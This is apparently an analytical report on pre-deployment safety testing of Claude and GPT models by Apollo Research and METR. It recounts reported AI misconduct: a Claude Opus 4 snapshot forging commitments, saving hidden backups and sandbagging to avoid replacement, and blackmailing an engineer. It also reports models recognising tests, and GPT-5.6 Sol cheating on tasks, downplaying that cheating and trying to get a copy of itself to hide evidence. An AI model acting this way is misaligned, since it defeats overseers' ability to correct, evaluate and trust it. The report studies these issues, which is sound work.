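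Apollo's summary in the system card has eight points and no percentages. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more often, and much more proactively, than any other leading model it had studied. The model sometimes kept up its deception when testers asked follow-up questions. It could also deliberately underperform when it discovered that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it.

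In one test, an invented farming company was about to replace the model. The model wrote a "legally binding" commitment to treat animals better, with forged signatures from regulators and shareholders and $5 billion in penalties for reversing it. It drafted a matching press release, saved hidden backups of the existing model, and wrote scripts to restore its files if anyone deleted them. Apollo called this its most extreme transcript but saw milder versions of the behavior in several others, including a few where the model had not been nudged. The plan would probably have failed even inside the simulation, because the model set up its scheduled task incorrectly.

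Apollo also reported in its summary that the snapshot was worse at sabotaging other AI models than two earlier Claude models. Apollo did not think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it schemed. But because of how often it schemed, Apollo wrote, "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally".

Neither Anthropic nor Apollo said when the test took place or how long Apollo had access. The model dated the forged commitment 29 April 2025. Apollo had begun generating a believable date for each scenario because newer models noticed implausible ones. If the date on the commitment was close to the real one, Apollo was testing about three weeks before the release.

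### The fault Anthropic already knew about

Anthropic blamed the results "largely but not entirely" on the snapshot's tendency to follow system prompts too readily. System prompts are the instructions that a developer gives a model before a user's first message, and early snapshots followed even plainly harmful ones. In simulation, when Anthropic's testers told the model it was a shopping assistant for illegal markets, it ordered fentanyl and stolen identities and searched at length for weapons-grade nuclear material. When told to sell sham medical products through an advice app, early snapshots complied almost every time.

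The early model's tendency to obey too readily could explain much of what Apollo saw. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", which it may have taken literally. Anthropic added that none of the tests used an ordinary assistant's prompt, and that obviously fake details, such as a company called SocialMedia Co., made the real risk hard to judge. It still called the increase in scheming compared with Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

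While investigating the obedience, Anthropic's staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts, and they restored it. Anthropic did not think the omission was the only cause, and the problem was largely gone only after the company made several other kinds of changes to the training. The final model very rarely took such harmful actions, and its compliance in the medical tests fell back to the low level of earlier Claude models.

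Anthropic wrote that Apollo's findings "largely mirrored" its own internal observations of the same snapshot, which implies that its staff saw the fault first, but it did not say when they found it. Its general practice of testing Opus 4 continuously during fine-tuning supports the claim. A year later, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) listed obedience to harmful system prompts among the problems that this testing had revealed. However, most of them work at Anthropic, and Apollo's test was part of the assessment they were describing, so their account does not show who noticed the fault first.

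### The retest came after the release

When Anthropic released the final model, it had no results from running Apollo's tests on it. In an October report on the risk that Opus 4 might commit sabotage, Anthropic (2025) explained that it could not have repeated the tests exactly because Apollo had not shared their full details. One critic of the release thought it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again.

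Anthropic relied instead on its own methods, chiefly an automated audit in which one AI model plays a user and tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test, and another model scores the conversation. The audit of the final Opus 4 covered 414 conversations, some of which gave the model a chance to evade its safeguards, much as Apollo's tests did. From this and similar evidence, Anthropic concluded that the final model would behave roughly like other released models in Apollo's scenarios.

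Apollo Research published the missing comparison between the early snapshot and the released model on 19 June, four weeks after the release and with Anthropic's permission. Without a nudge, or with no goal, the released model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot across the seven tasks, a statistically significant drop. It still schemed more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. Under the strong nudge, it schemed less on four tasks and more on three, and Apollo found no significant change overall.

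So Anthropic's prediction was too optimistic if the comparison is with its own Sonnet models. The pattern also fits poorly with its diagnosis that obedience to the system prompt caused most of the scheming. If that were right, fixing the obedience should have helped most where the prompt pushed hardest, but Apollo found the reverse. Anthropic may have trained the model to resist prompts that ask for harm, which a prompt to promote renewable energy at all costs does not do. Some other change in training may also explain the drop in scheming.

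Apollo also cautioned that its tests mix a model's ability to scheme with its inclination to, so a lower score could mean that a model is less able to scheme, less inclined to, or both. The score might also have been lower because the model recognized that it was being tested, though Apollo found that models wrote about being tested, and acted on it, in fewer than 1% of cases.

### Did the advice force the fix?

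One interpretation, favourable to Apollo, is that Apollo's report led Anthropic to treat a known weakness as urgent. Apollo probably tested in late April, and Anthropic completed the repair between the snapshot Apollo tested and the release. In June, Apollo explained that it had meant a "soft recommendation" to hold the snapshot back until Anthropic had investigated further and done more safety training, and Anthropic did both.

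Anthropic's October report gives this reading some support. Anthropic wrote that its alignment evaluations had influenced how much training it devoted to harmlessness and how much that training emphasised system prompts. It also listed Apollo's test among the key assessments in its alignment audit. If the statement about training covers Apollo's test, it is the closest Anthropic came to saying that Apollo had changed the model. But Anthropic did not single out Apollo and may have meant only its in-house tests.

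Apollo's involvement could also plausibly have pushed Anthropic to fix the fault. A company can put off a problem that only its own staff have seen, but Anthropic had hired an evaluator that would expect its findings to appear in the system card. Anthropic's managers would have known that either publishing or omitting the advice would look bad if the fault was still there.

The other reading is that Apollo confirmed a fault that Anthropic was already repairing. Anthropic's staff had seen the same behaviour in the same snapshot, including in situations very different from Apollo's tests, such as the illegal shopping. Any competent team would restore a missing dataset once it noticed the gap, with or without outside advice. Anthropic also almost certainly never meant to sell the early snapshot, so following the advice against releasing it required no change of plan. Following the advice against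 internal use could have been more disruptive, but Anthropic's reply to Apollo did not say whether staff were using that snapshot for ordinary work, or whether they stopped.

Apollo could not have known whether a fix was under way. In June, it wrote that the overall risk was hard to judge from outside because it had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what safeguards the company would add. Apollo remained unsure whether its advice had been adequate or overly cautious. It did not claim credit for the improvement, though it has good reason to.

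The second reading fits the public evidence better, at least for the obedience problem. Much of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in appearing to find its own faults, but Apollo's silence about its own role also supports this reading. Apollo may still have had a smaller influence that outsiders could not see, for example by getting Anthropic to start a planned repair sooner or add another round of training.

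Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model, for reasons unrelated to Apollo. It applied a standard it calls ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A donor who knew only that an evaluator had objected and that Anthropic then tightened its safeguards could easily assume that the objection led to the change.

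### What would settle it

Most of the facts that would decide between the two readings are private.

| Fact | Would suggest the advice forced the fix | Would suggest the fix was under way | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic's staff first recorded the obedience problem | After Apollo reported | Before Apollo reported | No date |
| When they found the missing dataset and began repairs | After Apollo reported | Before Apollo reported | No date |
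| What Anthropic changed in its training plan or launch date after reading the report | Extra training or a delay | Nothing | No |
| Whether Apollo found anything that Anthropic had missed | Yes, and Anthropic acted on it | No | Partly: Anthropic wrote that the findings "largely mirrored" its own |

The better score in Apollo's retest is public, but it would look the same whether Apollo's report prompted the fix or Anthropic had already found the fault itself. Anthropic could settle most of the question by publishing the dates when its staff first logged the fault and when Apollo's report arrived.

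METR is one of the few outsiders to have seen Apollo's private report, which has some details that Apollo did not publish. Anthropic shared it when METR reviewed the October risk report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the released model posed very little risk, but did not address who prompted the repair.

### What an obvious fault can hide

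A reader of the system card who had experience with conventional system audits raised a different worry. When an audit turns up many problems, nobody has time to look for the ones that are hard to find. The snapshot Apollo tested obeyed almost any system prompt, so Apollo could easily find scheming, and people could then blame the prompts for behaviour that had another cause. Anthropic had hired Apollo to find blind spots, and a test dominated by a fault Anthropic already knew about was a poor way to look for them.

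Later findings partly support this. The best-known result in the system card, that Opus 4 would often blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, came from Anthropic's own tests, which were set at a fictional company. In a version where the replacement model shared its values, Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84% of attempts. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model no other way to improve its odds of survival, but it was testing the released model, after it had fixed the system-prompt problem.

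Kutasov and colleagues now mostly attribute the blackmail to a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when Claude acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from its initial training text, including science fiction about AI. Apollo's scenarios also mostly used the model as an agent, so the same gap may explain some of the scheming that remained in the released version, though Kutasov and colleagues do not make that connection. Anthropic improved this training only in later models.

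Other faults in the snapshots could have made Apollo's results harder to interpret. Anthropic had accidentally trained Opus 4 on about 150,000 published transcripts from its own experiments on deceptive AI, and an early version sometimes took on the character of the deceptive AI in them. Anthropic added training to suppress this and thought it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more widely. METR asked about this character during its review, but Apollo had no information about the training that could have alerted it to the problem.

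Early testing gives the company time to act on what the evaluator finds. But the company might have fixed some of the faults anyway, which makes the findings less useful and the evaluator's influence harder to see. A second test on a near-final version would help with both problems, because the evaluator could see which faults remained and the company would have to answer for a model it was about to sell. Anthropic gave Apollo a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and later a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI went further with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when Apollo says it compared a representative final checkpoint with earlier ones.

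## Apollo Research on Claude Opus 4.6, tested without a formal assessment

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, four months after Opus 4, and Apollo's results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* looked far better. An early snapshot used strategic deception in 0% of cases, compared with up to 12% for other models, depending on the task. It schemed rarely, and only when a prompt strongly pushed it towards a goal that rewarded scheming. Unlike the Opus 4 snapshot, it did not escalate its plans unprompted.

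Apollo also found that the snapshot deliberately underperformed when clues in the test suggested that a high score would lead its developers to remove an ability. The snapshot often wrote in its reasoning, correctly, that it was in a test of honesty or alignment. Apollo put the rate of unambiguous remarks of this kind at 58%, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some cases the snapshot was more likely to be honest in runs where it showed this awareness, so Apollo wrote that it could not rule out that awareness partly explained the low deception rates. Fortune (2025) reported that caveat a week later, alongside Anthropic's description of Sonnet 4.5 as its most aligned model yet.

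Apollo had little time to test the model. Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" but did not say when Apollo's access began. miclchen quotes a paper by Stein and colleagues that puts Apollo's access at less than a week, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives one week for the model's outside evaluators. Both figures are consistent with the only firm date in the system card, 22 September, when Britain's AI Security Institute got its snapshot.

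Anthropic also had the right to redact anything its outside testers published about Sonnet 4.5, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But it did print Apollo's caveat in the system card, so it was willing to publish an unflattering point.

Anthropic's own staff had seen the same problem. The model voiced suspicion, or refused because of it, in about 13% of the transcripts from the company's automated audit. Anthropic called this "an urgent sign" that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. It still trusted its overall result, mainly because the model had behaved similarly in pilot use and in the tests, and because the scenarios that aroused suspicion would have seemed odd to a human too. Anthropic reported no changes in response to Apollo's warning, which largely repeated what the company already knew.

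### Why a low rate is hard to interpret

Tests for scheming have to use invented scenarios to find out how a model behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. This works well enough unless the model recognises the test, in which case testers learn only how it behaves when it thinks someone is watching.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a model deceives in 10% of the runs where it believes the scenario is real and never where it recognizes the test. If it recognizes the test in 60% of runs, testers will see deception in 4% of runs, and 100 runs will almost certainly include at least one case. If it recognizes the test in 95% of runs, testers will see deception in only 0.5% of runs, and there is about a 60% chance that 100 runs will show none. Testers can't tell from the model's remarks which of these rates applies, because it may notice the test without mentioning it.

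Opus 4.6 seems to have done this often. Britain's AI Security Institute found, in results published in the model's system card, that Opus 4.6 mentioned testing in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but was better than either at telling which of two conversations was a test. Anthropic's own experiments had similar results, and the company concluded that the model was not consistently forthright about what it had noticed. One commentator predicted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* that later versions would recognise tests more often and mention it less, partly because the answer would be too obvious to need working out.

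Discarding the runs in which a model says it suspects a test doesn't solve the problem. Testers would still keep the runs in which it noticed but didn't say so. They would also tend to lose the most revealing scenarios, because scenarios that offer an extreme temptation often look staged.

Awareness of being tested can also increase bad behaviour. Anthropic raised the possibility that earlier models had recognised its tests as fiction and "played along", in which case their bad scores exaggerated the danger. So a fall from 12% to 0% might mean that the new model is more honest, that it is better at spotting tests, or that it behaves well when it suspects a test, whereas older models played along.

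To separate these explanations, testers have to change how aware the model is of being tested and keep the rest of the test the same. They can try to make the scenario more convincing by reading transcripts to find what gave it away, replacing those details, and checking whether the model still notices. They then have to run older models on the new version, because a rate of deception means little without a comparison. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests. UK AISI shared early results from its realistic tests of research sabotage in November 2025 and was still improving and expanding the tests the following year.

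Testers can also suppress a model's internal representation of being in a test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6. But outside testers used Anthropic's models through an API, according to a company statement quoted by the Future of Life Institute. An API ordinarily takes in text and returns text, so they would have needed deeper access to copy the method.

Evaluators can do some of this rebuilding between releases, and Apollo had good reason to, because it had met the same problem in joint research with OpenAI published twelve days before Sonnet 4.5 came out. But evaluators can only find out whether a new model recognizes a test by running that model on it, so they don't learn how much rebuilding they need to do until the access window has opened.

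### Two checkpoints and no verdict

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. That left at most eight working days before launch day, and miclchen reports that Apollo's actual testing window was shorter. The European code's 20 working days would have run until 20 February.

Anthropic reported the outcome on page 119 of a system card more than 200 pages long. It wrote that the work with Apollo "did not yield conclusive results", then printed a paragraph that it said Apollo "co-wrote and endorsed". In that paragraph, Apollo said its preliminary testing had found no instances of egregious misalignment but high levels of voiced evaluation awareness. Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected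 to take a significant amount of time, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. The paragraph ends with the statement that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6."

Apollo Research confirmed this on its website. So Apollo chose not to give a verdict, and Anthropic released the model without waiting for one. Neither said whether Apollo had asked for more time or Anthropic had offered it.

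Claude Opus 4.6 often voiced awareness of being tested in Apollo's tests but seldom did in the British institute's, which suggests that Apollo's scenarios were part of the problem. The institute reported findings after three working days, though it warned that the model's awareness complicated them. It had probably done more of the slow work of making its tests realistic beforehand. Apollo's difficulty therefore came from both its existing tests and the short window, though a longer window would have given it a chance to fix the tests.

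### Whether the release depended on Apollo

As far as the system card shows, the lack of a formal assessment from Apollo did not delay the release. Anthropic's account of the release decision focused on dangerous abilities. Its staff tested whether Opus 4.6 could automate the work of a junior researcher or give serious help to someone building weapons of mass destruction, and another internal team reviewed their report. The chief executive and the official responsible for the company's scaling policy then decided what safeguards the model needed. Anthropic said it had drawn on third-party assessments, but it did not name Apollo there. No step required an outside finding on scheming, so an evaluator that could not reach a conclusion about it had no formal way to delay the release.

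Anthropic reached its own conclusion about scheming, writing that it did not think evaluation awareness was "preventing us from learning about important alignment issues in Opus 4.6". It had much better evidence than Apollo, whose position this seems to contradict, because it had seen the model do real work, where a model has much less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic's staff had used snapshots of the model for ordinary work during late training and sent in hundreds of observations, and an automated monitor had checked about 10% of the model's actions in its coding tool. In the week of 26 January, when Apollo received its second checkpoint, Anthropic was also comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 in conversations with Claude's users.

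So Anthropic's confidence may well have been justified, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and one purpose of hiring Apollo was to have someone other than Anthropic look. Anthropic was short of time too, and admitted that it had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluations "under time pressure". A misaligned model could in principle have exploited this, though Anthropic did not think the risk was significant here.

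One critic of the system card argued in *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* that Anthropic had buried Apollo's failure to reach a result as a procedural footnote when it should have been an alarm. "Footnote" is a little unfair, because Anthropic gave Apollo's work its own subsection, listed in the table of contents. But Anthropic left the episode out of its key findings on alignment. METR (2026) recounted in a review that Anthropic's separate risk report, published five days after the release, counted external testing among the grounds for finding no evidence of dangerous hidden goals. If Apollo's own account of its work is right, that work adds nothing to those grounds.

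### What declining says about Apollo

Apollo's refusal to give a formal assessment is good evidence of its independence. It told readers, in Anthropic's own document, to give its work no weight. It could have truthfully written only that it had found no instances of egregious misalignment. That would have given Anthropic a reassuring sentence from a respected evaluator, and few readers would have asked how hard Apollo had looked. The refusal also makes Apollo's other results somewhat more believable, since readers learn little from an evaluator that always gives a verdict.

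Apollo had a selfish reason to do the same thing. It would have looked terrible if it had cleared Opus 4.6 after a week or so and the model had later turned out to be a schemer. But donors should want evaluators to protect their reputations this way, so the motive hardly matters.

Anthropic also deserves some credit, since it controlled the system card and could have left Apollo out. But publishing the statement had very little downside for Anthropic. Apollo had advised against releasing the Opus 4 snapshot, but it gave no such advice here, and a statement that the tests showed nothing either way gave Anthropic no problem to fix. Apollo's refusal is strong evidence of what it is willing to put its name to, but not that it changed anything Anthropic did. There is no sign that Anthropic moved the launch, extended the access or altered the model because Apollo could not reach a conclusion.

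Apollo did take on some rushed work that winter, assessing a near-final checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on the same day as Opus 4.6. It reported that the model scored near-perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, beating the human baselines. A model's awareness that it is being tested is less of an obstacle to a finding like this, since a high score shows that the model has the skill. Running both projects at once may have left Apollo with fewer people to build new tests for Opus 4.6, but neither company has said so.

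Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.6 system card that it remained interested in outside testing with Apollo and others, but all four later entries on Apollo's page, which run to July 2026, concern models from OpenAI and Meta. One possible explanation is that evaluators get fewer invitations after embarrassing a client, even mildly. It is just as possible that Apollo turned down further short tests, or that it ran some and published nothing. The public record doesn't show which explanation is correct.

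### Evaluations as a second priority

Apollo was already rethinking its work when it received the first Opus 4.6 checkpoint. Five days earlier, it had published *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026), which called for research into which causes of scheming larger-scale training would reduce and which it would make worse. Apollo's experience with Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have slowed this change.

In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo announced that its research agenda had shifted from evaluations to this science of scheming, and that evaluations were "now our second priority". Apollo continued testing and was still hiring people to run evaluation campaigns with AI developers. It called these campaigns "central to the agenda" because researchers need to observe the newest models to tell general patterns from the quirks of one system. Still, a donor who gives to Apollo's scheming research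 because companies let it test their models would be paying partly for work that Apollo now ranks second.

Apollo's stated reason was that evaluations "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do." It expects training on longer tasks to push models towards subtle deception and rule-breaking, and models' greater awareness of their situation to make both harder to detect and correct. It also reported that models already appear more aligned when they reason about oversight. If that tendency grows with scale, a company could train a model that behaves well mainly when it expects to be checked, and an evaluator with a few days to test the finished model would probably see only the good behaviour.

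## METR on GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with deeper access and company approval of the text

Apollo could not determine how Opus 4.6 would behave when it thought nobody was watching. Six months earlier, METR had faced a related problem with OpenAI's GPT-5, which might have been sandbagging, and had asked OpenAI for information that testing could not provide.

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore had up to four weeks before the release, compared with about three for o3. But it shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August, only six days before the release.

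### Reading the model's reasoning and questioning the company

METR reviewed samples of GPT-5's reasoning, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about how it had trained GPT-5 and what its staff knew about the model. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR called the test a big step forward because of these two additions.

METR needed both because GPT-5's measured time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes could also have come from a more capable model that was hiding its ability. So METR had an AI monitor search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR found many cases of cheating but judged that the model was unlikely to be holding back. That judgement would mean little if OpenAI had penalised the model in training for writing down thoughts about underperforming, because the model might then have learned to leave them out. Only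 OpenAI knew whether it had done this, so METR had to ask.

METR also looked further ahead than in its earlier tests. It concluded that GPT-5 was very unlikely to lead to automated AI research or to autonomous replication, the danger ARC Evals had looked for in GPT-4. METR extended this conclusion to later models, provided they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3. Because the conclusion also covered models OpenAI had not finished building, it partly addressed METR's complaint that testing just before release comes too late.

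### What METR took on trust

METR repeated the exercise that November for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model. In its report, METR set out which of its assumptions depended on OpenAI's word. One was that training had not taught the model to mislead evaluators. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. Another was that METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew. OpenAI said that it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

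METR wrote that it had assumed these statements were true without independently verifying them. If any had been false, part of the argument would have failed. The 81 transcripts METR checked for sandbagging would have provided almost no evidence if training had put pressure on the model's reasoning, and the time horizon estimate would have been too low if OpenAI had withheld a much better scaffold.

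The whole conclusion would probably still have held, because METR had its own evidence. The model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes fitted the trend from earlier models. It also failed all five attempts at each of two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. METR thought a model this unreliable was unlikely to carry out sophisticated sabotage without leaving traces.

OpenAI's assurance of "no direct training pressure" leaves room for indirect pressure, and "no known evidence" covers only what the people answering knew. The public also has only METR's summary of OpenAI's answers. Still, a company that gives written answers to an outsider has some reason to be accurate, since a former employee could later contradict them. Such answers are better than none, but much weaker than letting METR check the training records.

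METR assessed whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside OpenAI but left this risk out of its Codex-Max evaluation, partly because a convincing answer might require much deeper collaboration with the company.

METR had two weeks to test Codex-Max but lost much of that time. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, which OpenAI confirmed as final on 11 November. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected nearly all its published results after this warning, and it sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. A donor who read only that METR tested the model "over two weeks" would overestimate how much of that time went into the published results.

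### What OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was offering more. METR listed:

- the final checkpoint, where METR had often had to settle for earlier ones;
- a "railfree" version of the model;
- the raw chain of thought;
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for coding agents, for outside assessors;
- updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report, its assessment of several companies' internal agents earlier that year.

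Neither METR nor OpenAI defined "railfree", but it presumably means a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, or had trained to refuse far fewer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) supports this reading. It describes a "railfree checkpoint" that OpenAI gave to SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, and separately mentions that OpenAI had switched off its content filters. The model itself therefore seems to differ, not just the filters around it.

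Outside evaluators had rarely received such a version before. They also had good reason to want the raw reasoning, because someone who read only Sol's messages to users would have missed much of its cheating. UK AISI found that Sol often played down its cheating in those messages while describing the same tactics as cheating in its reasoning.

METR did not say how long it had Sol, which makes the length of its access hard to compare with the other tests. The omission is strange given the day-by-day log for Codex-Max.

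### One set of attempts, three time horizons

METR ran Sol on its standard suite of software tasks and found that it cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR had seen the same kind of reward hacking in o3. In some attempts, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer.

The time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts.

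| Cheating attempts count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Nothing; METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well on them as on its other attempts |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Cheating is as good a sign of ability as solving the task |

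The figures are so far apart because of how METR calculates a time horizon. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, log(p / (1 − p)) = b(log h − log t). Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person t hours, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a model tries a 16-hour task ten times, with four honest successes, four honest failures and two cheating attempts. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR discards it and 60% if it counts as success. METR's figures for Codex-Max imply a slope, b, of about 0.8. If this task alone fixed the position of a curve with that slope, the time horizon would be about 10, 16 or 26 hours, so counting the two cheating attempts as successes instead of failures would nearly triple it.

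Sol's spread was much wider. After METR discarded the attempts in which Sol cheated, it had no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. That is why the upper limit was an implausible 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours is far above the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

METR did not trust the 11.3-hour figure either, although it comes from METR's standard method, which counts detected cheating as failure. The figure could be much too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it without cheating. It also depends on METR detecting the cheating, since any undetected cheating would have counted as a success. METR added that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have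 produced a different number from the same model.

Cheating had affected METR's earlier results much less. For Codex-Max, METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts, and people confirmed 14 as cheating. Counting those as successes would have raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, which would not have changed METR's conclusions. Seven months later, the choice of whether to count cheating attempts as successes changed the result more than twentyfold.

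### What METR relied on instead

METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Based on these, it believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's risk framework.

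This is a reasonable guess, but neither the benchmarks nor the trend is a good substitute for a measurement. OpenAI selected and ran the benchmarks. The trend can be used to estimate what a typical new model should be able to do, but a pre-release test is supposed to find out whether this model is typical. METR had warned in the Codex-Max report that it could not rule out a sharp break in the trend.

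METR's conclusion also did not establish whether Sol reached "High" for self-improvement, a lower threshold than Critical that OpenAI had to assess. OpenAI classified Sol as below High after its own tests, one of which used 41 real bugs from its research experiments. METR's finding is compatible with that classification.

OpenAI shared reports with METR of incidents from its internal use of Sol. These reports and METR's own observations showed that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring because, if OpenAI's monitoring and the model's readable reasoning had exposed these faults, they would probably also expose systematic power-seeking.

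The argument has some force, because a company that finds and reports embarrassing incidents is likely to be looking properly, and METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. But a monitor that catches clumsy misbehaviour may still miss more careful misbehaviour. METR acknowledged that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because such a model might have learned to avoid detection. It noted that in one incident the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. OpenAI also found that Sol was better than its predecessors at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, though it succeeded only 1.3% of the time at a typical length, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

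METR wrote that an outsider cannot use a traditional pre-deployment test to check whether a company's models are merely getting better at evading its monitors, because that requires deep access to internal systems. OpenAI had given METR more access for Sol than for any earlier model, and METR used the result to argue that this kind of test was not enough.

METR had much the same trouble with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 that month. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on the model's ability. METR (2026) wrote that it would need more hard tasks that were ready to use, which longer access would not have supplied. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also getting harder to measure. They were testing public models, so the problem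 does not depend on access, and donors can help METR build harder tasks whether or not any company gives it access.

### Whether OpenAI acted on the findings

OpenAI's system card for Sol reported METR's main finding, including METR's view that the time horizon was not a robust measurement. OpenAI's own explanation was that training the model to be more persistent can lead it to keep pursuing a task by means the tester did not intend. OpenAI left the three figures and METR's remark about concealment out of its summary but linked to METR's full report.

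OpenAI did not name any change it made to the model or the release because of METR. It said that reducing this sort of overreach was a major focus of research for future models, but it would have known about the problem without METR. OpenAI had found through its own monitoring that Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and UK AISI had seen attempted cheating in 12% of its samples from one set of tests. For GPT-5 and Codex-Max, METR reported low risk, so OpenAI had little to act on.

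Between 2025 and 2026, OpenAI went from giving METR earlier checkpoints and a seven-day window for GPT-4.5 to sharing reasoning traces, written assurances and finally a railfree model. METR had publicly asked for deeper access and wrote the checklist that OpenAI answered, so it very probably influenced the written assurances. The railfree model and the raw reasoning look more like general policy, because OpenAI also gave SecureBio a railfree version of Sol and gave UK AISI the full reasoning.

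### Who approves the text

Deeper access came with more company control over publication. For Sol, METR accepted a non-disclosure agreement and approval of its text by OpenAI's communications and legal staff. The same terms had applied to Codex-Max. METR disclosed them in a note on independence at the top of each post.

In a footnote, METR said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety. METR said the review had not led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or to make any other change it considered problematic. It was free to publish the parts of its work that depended only on public information, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on anything else. METR therefore told readers that its evaluation of Sol "shouldn't be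 interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on.

The GPT-5 report went through a similar review. When a reader asked about the redactions, Lucas Sato of METR listed three: further details and specific wording from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report of 1 August. He said none had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a public report not intended as formal oversight.

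There is no sign that OpenAI abused its power over the text, and companies have legitimate secrets to protect. METR's openness about the terms also makes its account more credible, since readers might not have learned of them otherwise. But the cuts removed material that outsiders would want in order to check METR's argument, above all the exact assurances. It is also odd to involve communications staff in a confidentiality check, since lawyers and engineers could do it without them.

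The larger problem is that as METR gets better evidence through deeper access, OpenAI can lawfully suppress more of its argument. If METR scores a model on its own tasks, it can usually repeat the work after release and publish without permission. It could not have done this with its conclusions about Sol, which rested on benchmark scores and incident reports from OpenAI.

METR's clean record under these terms is also hard to interpret, because readers see only the reports that OpenAI approved and might never learn of one it blocked. None of the published reports contained a conclusion that OpenAI had a strong reason to block. The informal understanding will be seriously tested only if METR finds that a model is too dangerous to release and can prove it only with OpenAI's confidential information.

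METR obtained one better term from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

### Anthropic's terms for Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI wrote its own summary of METR's work on Sol for the system card, and METR published a longer post separately. When METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic's system card instead included METR's own summary, which Anthropic could edit but METR had to approve.

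METR had more room to explain itself about Sol, but people who read only the system card got OpenAI's version. Readers of Anthropic's card got wording that METR had accepted, but could not tell from it what Anthropic had altered. METR could presumably refuse to put its name to a text it disliked, which would have left Anthropic without an agreed summary. That protects METR from being misquoted, but it would not help METR publish something that Anthropic wanted to keep private.

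The Opus 5.5 test was also narrower. METR asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR had access for as long as it did with Claude Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier.

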